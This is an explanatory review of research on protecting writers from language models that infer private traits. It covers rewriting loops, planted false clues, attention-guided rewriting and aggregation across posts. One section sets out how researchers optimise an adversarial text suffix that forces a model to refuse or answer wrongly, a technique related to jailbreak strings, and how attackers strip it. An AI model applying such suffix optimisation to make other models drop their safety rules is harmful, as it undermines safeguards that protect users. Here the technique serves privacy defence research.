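People who try to remove clues by hand often change the wrong part. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short synthetic comments, told them which trait a language model could infer from each one, and asked them to rewrite the comments to prevent the inference. 28% of the participants' rewrites succeeded, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's.

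One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", but the model could still infer the city because few famous palaces have such a ghost. A participant prevented the inference by writing "the local ghost story spot", changing the monarch to a man and leaving out the ornate halls.

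Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by method, and some used more than one:

| Method | Share of rewrites that used it | Share of those that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting the clue | 33% | 63% |
| Making it more general | 19% | 67% |
| Making it ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The last column overstates how often each method works, because the researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures. The figure for ambiguity is also based on only 14 rewrites. Still, rewording did clearly worse than deleting or generalising, which would make sense if rewording usually leaves the clue in place.

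Masking software also leaves clues in the text. In one test post about Belgian beer, Microsoft's Azure Language service replaced "Belgian", "afternoon" and "students" with asterisks but left "yebo", a Zulu word for "yes". GPT-4 then correctly guessed that the writer lived in South Africa.

### Guess, explain, rewrite

That example comes from Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*. Their own method, adversarial anonymisation, uses one language model to find the clues and another to remove them:

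1. The first model guesses the writer's traits and explains which parts of the text led to each guess.
2. The second model uses the explanation to delete or generalise those parts. Its instructions tell it not to invent anything.
3. The first model guesses again from the new text alone. The loop stops when it can no longer infer the traits, or after a fixed number of rounds.

In the beer post, the loop changed "yebo" to "indeed" and removed the "coastal winds". GPT-4 then guessed the United States, Canada and Australia. But the post still revealed that the writer was a school principal, because the loop only removes clues to traits on its list. *RAT-Bench* (2026), which compares 12 anonymisation tools, says developers need to improve protection of unlisted traits.

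Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier study of inference. GPT-4 guessed traits correctly 86.7% of the time from the original comments and 66.3% after Azure had masked them. Its accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds of the loop and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 repeatedly anonymised the text without the explanations, five rounds gave less protection than two rounds of the loop.

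The loop hid precise locations much better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city 1.3% of the time and the right country 46.1% of the time, compared with 24.6% and 59.2% after masking.

Some of the remaining correct guesses needed no direct evidence. If someone writes about shades of lipstick, a model may guess that the writer is a woman even after the loop has removed every direct reference to sex. No rewrite could prevent that guess without changing the topic. However, the 41.6% figure makes the defence look slightly stronger than it is, because GPT-4 was both the model inside the loop and the final attacker. Other strong models were about four percentage points more accurate on the five-round texts.

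### What the writer loses

One synthetic post, by a writer aged 45, joked about late-1980s fashion. The loop gradually removed the details that made it funny:

| Version | Details still in the post | GPT-4's guesses at the writer's age |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Madonna, Spice Girls, neon windbreakers, shoulder pads | 43, 44, 45 |
| Round 1 | Spice Girls, neon windbreakers, shoulder pads | 38, 40, 42 |
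| Round 2 | Neon windbreakers, shoulder pads | 42, 45, 48 |
| Round 3 | "certain fashion choices" | 28, 32, 35 |

The second round removed the reference to the Spice Girls but moved the guesses back towards the right answer. Only the third round hid the writer's age, and by then the text had lost its joke.

Staab and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge 200 anonymised synthetic texts, half of them masked by Azure and half rewritten by the loop. These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

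| Judgement | Azure | Loop, round 1 | Loop, round 2 | Loop, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is readable | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| It keeps the original meaning | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| It could replace the original in an online conversation | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Readers clearly preferred the loop's texts to texts masked with asterisks, but each extra round removed some meaning. The reader study did not include the five-round texts, which gave the best privacy. Its judges also had not written the texts themselves, and a writer may care more than a stranger about a lost joke.

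### Steering the guess to a false answer

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) plants false evidence about the writer, whereas the loop is meant to remove evidence. The writer or the software picks a false value for a trait, such as a low income for someone with a middle income. One model guesses the trait, and if the guess is right, another rewrites the post as though someone with the false value had written it. These steps repeat until the first model guesses wrong.

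On 525 synthetic conversations, this cut the accuracy of Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, from 71.2% to 7.2%. When Frikha and colleagues ran the earlier loop on the same texts, accuracy was 43.2%. However, in the 7.2% test, Phi-3-small made the guesses inside the loop, rewrote the texts and then acted as the attacker, so the loop had usually continued until the same model guessed wrong.

A better test used Llama-3-70B to guess facts about the writer and rewrite the text, with Phi-3-small as the attacker. Adding a false target lowered the attacker's accuracy from 36.4% to 13.0%, so false clues helped a great deal even against a different model.

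The planted clues also made the texts less faithful. A language model that scored the texts for readability, meaning and invented content gave the earlier loop 98.8 out of 100 and IncogniText 92.2. On 196 real Reddit posts, the scores were 98.0 and 87.5. The judging model penalised the planted clues as inventions, and Frikha and colleagues reply that the writer wants them there. That is reasonable for a joke about haircuts, but a false clue about income could lead to unsuitable advice for someone asking about debt.

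Frikha and colleagues also tested rewriting software with a differential privacy guarantee, and found the same conflict between protecting privacy and preserving meaning as with random word replacement. A strict setting cut the attacker's accuracy to 27.8%, but the usefulness score fell to 39.1. A looser setting scored 91.9 for usefulness but left the attacker's accuracy at 62.5%.

Steering every guess to a false value shares Adv4SG's weakness. Frikha and colleagues warn that the true value may become obvious by its absence. Suppose a trait has five possible values, the software picks one of the four false ones at random for each post, and every post misleads the attacker. The chance that the attacker's guesses have included all four false values, leaving only the true one, is 78% after ten posts and almost 99% after 20. Frikha and colleagues suggest sometimes choosing the true value as the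 target, as AttriGuard does.

### Finding the words to rewrite

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines TRACE, a more detailed version of the loop, with a string of text that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer.

TRACE adds a list of suspicious words to the explanation. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that controls how much that token contributes. TRACE gives Llama-2-7B, a small open model, the post followed by a question about the trait, and records the attention weights just before the model answers. If word $w$ consists of tokens $i$ to $j$, and $a_z$ is the weight of token $z$, the word's score is

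$$\alpha(w) = \sum_{z=i}^{j} a_z$$

TRACE selects the ten words with the highest scores, or 30 in one dataset. A second model guesses the trait and explains its reasoning in steps, quoting evidence from the post for each. The rewriting model receives the words and the reasoning. Its instructions allow it to change "my husband" to "my partner" but not to "my wife". The process repeats for up to five rounds.

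In a post about cutting one's own hair to avoid Zürich's barbers, the reasoning picked out mentions of a high income, local prices and spending on Reddit extras. The attention scores also picked out "swiss", "CH" and "WaldGänger", a German word that hints at the writer's way of life.

These are the attackers' accuracies on the 525 synthetic conversations:

| Attacker | Original text | Earlier loop, GPT-3.5 rewriting | TRACE, GPT-3.5 rewriting | Earlier loop, GPT-4o rewriting | TRACE, GPT-4o rewriting |
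|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.71% | 29.14% | 22.48% | 23.05% | 20.19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.62% | 37.14% | 26.86% | 27.05% | 25.14% |
| GPT-4o | 71.24% | 39.05% | 28.38% | 25.71% | 26.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.38% | 37.71% | 33.90% | 26.29% | 23.81% |

TRACE helped most when the rewriting model was weak. With GPT-4o as the attacker, switching the earlier loop's rewriter from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o protected text slightly better than adding TRACE did. On SynthPAI, a second set of synthetic comments, TRACE did clearly better than the loop even with GPT-4o as the rewriter, at 33.93% against 41.90% (lower is better).

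Yan and colleagues also ran a test on real Reddit comments that they collected and labelled. With GPT-4o as both rewriter and attacker, the attacker's accuracy fell from 78.57% to 41.43% with the loop and to 30.00% with TRACE. They do not give the number of guesses in this test, but every percentage they report for it is a multiple of 1/70. If there were 70 guesses, the attacker made eight fewer correct guesses with TRACE than with the loop.

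These figures count only the attacker's first guess. On the synthetic conversations, with GPT-3.5 as both rewriter and attacker, TRACE cut first-guess accuracy to 26.86%, but the right answer was still among the top three guesses 56.38% of the time.

The extra privacy also came with some loss of meaning. When GPT-3.5 did the rewriting, a language model scored TRACE's texts 80.83 out of 100 for usefulness and the loop's texts 91.66. The paper reports a smaller gap for GPT-4o, 86.65 against 88.29. But it pairs those scores with accuracy figures for texts that GPT-3.5 rewrote, so the trade-off is unclear.

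In one published example, a man in Montreal recalls his teenage love of James Bond. TRACE replaced "a bloke in Montreal" with "a person in a city" and the Bond films with "famous movies". The attacker's guess about the writer's gender changed from male to female, but a reader could no longer tell which films the post was about.

### A suffix that makes the model refuse

The second part of the defence adds a string of text, usually at the end, without changing the writer's own words. Other researchers had used similar strings to make language models ignore their safety rules. Yan and colleagues searched for strings that make a model decline to profile the writer.

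Let $s$ be the suffix, $y_1$ and $y_2$ the first two tokens of the model's answer, and $R$ a set containing "apologize" and "cannot". The search tries to maximise

$$J(s) = \log p(y_1 = \text{"I"}) + 5 \log p(y_2 \in R \mid y_1 = \text{"I"})$$

The software starts with a handwritten string, replaces a few tokens at random and keeps the change if the score improves. It first raises the probability that the answer begins with "I" until it reaches 0.8. It then raises the probability that the second token is a refusal word until it reaches 0.55. Each trial takes little compute because the model produces only one or two tokens.

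The suffix alone cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 53.71% to 1.71%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 57.14% to 0%. When TRACE also rewrote the text, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 0.19% with GPT-3.5 as the rewriter and 1.52% with GPT-4o.

Zero accuracy does not mean that the attacker knows nothing, because anyone who gets a refusal can still guess. Yan and colleagues account for this with a figure they call the attack success rate. Here it means the success of the party inferring the trait, not the share of texts whose label a perturbation changes. If a trait has $k$ possible values, each refusal counts as $1/k$ of a correct answer:

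$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{correct answers} + \sum_{\text{refusals}} 1/k}{\text{number of questions}}$$

For example, if the model refuses 100 questions about sex, with two possible answers, the attacker gets credit for 50 correct answers. By this measure, attackers facing the suffix scored 14.10% against Llama-2-7B's refusals and 13.48% against Llama-3.1-8B's. A real attacker could do better than random guessing by choosing the most common value or asking another model.

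Qwen2.5-7B often gave an answer even after starting to refuse. For this model, Yan and colleagues searched for a suffix that raised the probability of a particular wrong answer. Adding the suffix cut accuracy from 57.52% to 10.29%, or to 4.38% when TRACE had first rewritten the text with GPT-4o. In one example, the model listed several signs that the writer was a man and then answered "Female". An attacker who read the explanation would notice the contradiction.

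### Taking the suffix off

The search needs the probability of each token, so Yan and colleagues did not optimise suffixes for GPT-4o or Gemini. A suffix can also work on models it was not optimised for. One that they optimised on three Llama models together cut the accuracy of two newer Llama models to 6.86% and zero. But all five models came from the same family, and a data broker may use a model from a different one.

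The tests also made the attacker's model choose the most likely token every time, whereas many services pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a suffix only just met the two thresholds, a model that picked tokens at random would begin with one of the chosen refusals 44% of the time (0.8 × 0.55), and the attacker could keep repeating the request.

An attacker can also remove the suffix. Deleting between 8 and 64 characters from the end raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 1.71% to 27.43%, though Llama-3.1-8B's rose only to 0.76%. When GPT-4o cleaned the text first, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 23.62% and Llama-3.1-8B's was 33.90%. Yan and colleagues consider this substantial protection because accuracy without a defence was over 50%.

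These attacks were mild, however. One published suffix is about 250 characters long, so deleting 64 characters would leave most of it. An attacker who removed the whole suffix would recover the original post with every clue intact. The string also works at the beginning or in the middle of a post, which would defeat simple trimming, but it would still stand out. The published example mixes fragments of computer code with a misspelled request to begin with an apology.

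Yan and colleagues report that texts with a suffix were about 98% similar to the originals, as measured by a sentence encoder. The suffix left the writer's own words unchanged, so a high score is weak evidence of whether anyone would post a text with 250 characters of gibberish at the end. They did not ask human readers. TRACE gives the writer a second defence, since removing the suffix would reveal only the rewritten text.

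### Newer attackers and longer documents

In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the original loop against a newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 151 short synthetic online texts and 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and tried six rewriting models. They measured the share of personal facts that the attacker could no longer infer, with partial credit for vague answers.

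The loop protected 70% to 80% of the facts about the people who wrote the online texts, depending on the rewriting model, but only 34% to 51% of the facts about the people who had brought the court cases. The judgments were about 15 times as long as the online texts and gave the attacker more context. The facts in this test included names and email addresses, which are easier to remove than indirect clues, so the figures are not comparable with those for Reddit profiles.

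On the judgments, a simpler method often worked better. When GPT-4.1 was given a list of personal details to redact, it protected 67% of the facts about everyone mentioned, compared with 36% for the loop using the same model. The redacted judgments were less useful, however, scoring 0.75 against 0.86. The loop protected fewer facts partly because it concentrated on one person and left clues about the others, so a writer who posts about a partner or a colleague may need to protect more than one person.

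### Who receives the original

If GPT-4o rewrites a post, OpenAI receives the original, just as a social network would if Adv4SG ran on its page. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) warns that prompts and conversation logs can contain sensitive information even if the provider never trains a model on them.

Running the software on one's own device avoids this. In Staab and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model too large for most home computers, protected text almost as well as GPT-4. Frikha and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, on examples of IncogniText's rewriting. The training lowered the attacker's accuracy from 40.8% to 18.1%, but it also lowered the usefulness score from 94.3 to 88.2.

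Cost is a smaller obstacle. Staab and colleagues estimated that one round with GPT-4 cost less than 3.5 cents per comment at 2023 prices, and that five rounds with a small open model cost about 0.2 cents.

### Many posts by the same writer

A rewrite that protects one post may not protect an account. If each rewritten post has a 5% chance of revealing the writer's city, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 posts reveals it is 92%. Clues from writing style also accumulate across posts. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an attacker's top eight candidates included the right Reddit user 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16.

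Their own method, AAST, therefore chooses the rewrites for a whole set of posts together. It first summarises each post, and a language model writes several new versions from the summary. AAST discards the half that are closest in style to the original. It then splits the account's posts into two groups and picks the version $c$ of each post that gives the lowest value of

$$L(c) = \alpha\, s_{\text{own}}(c) - (1 - \alpha)\, s_{\text{others}}(c)$$

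Here $s_{\text{own}}$ is the similarity between the two groups, $s_{\text{others}}$ is the similarity to the most similar groups of posts by other people, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A low value means the writer's posts look less like each other and more like other people's. If several versions score almost equally well, AAST chooses between them by comparing short strings of characters.

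Ma and colleagues tested this on 250 Reddit users. With eight original posts in each group, the right account was always among the attacker's top eight candidates. With a single post rewritten by AAST, it was among them 2.9% of the time, about as often as with random guessing. Protection weakened as the groups grew. In a similar test on 250 bloggers, with 16 rewritten posts per group, the right account was in the top eight 61.4% of the time. Two earlier methods that rewrite each post separately did worse, at 83.6% and 94.0%.

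The attacker in these tests measured style with the same kind of model that AAST used to choose the rewrites, which could make AAST look better than it is. But AAST also outperformed the two earlier methods against an older attack based on short strings of characters.

AAST would be awkward to use in a real conversation because it chooses replacements for a writer's posts together, whereas people publish one at a time and cannot easily change posts that others have copied. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that topics, events and preferences can survive the rewriting, so the method does more to hide style than facts. Making posts resemble other people's also creates a risk that an attacker will attribute them to the wrong person.

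### Text that stays online

Someone who rewrites a post today can test it only against today's models, but an attacker can save the post and try again with a later one. Yan and colleagues found that accuracy varied with the attacker's model. Given the same TRACE texts, rewritten by GPT-3.5, Llama-2-7B inferred the right trait 22.48% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 33.90%. A stronger rewriter may remove more of the clues later models could use. When GPT-4o rewrote the texts, Gemini's accuracy was 23.81%, lower than GPT-4o's own.

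The newest attackers in these rewriting tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are probably better at finding the clues that a rewrite leaves, and Claude Fable 5.2 can name some writers from a single unedited text. There is little evidence from writers protecting their own posts, since the participants in both human studies worked with synthetic texts.

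Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent profiles of 33 of these scientists who had discussed their past research. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not confirm them. Redacting more of the transcripts now would not help those nine people if someone had already saved a copy.
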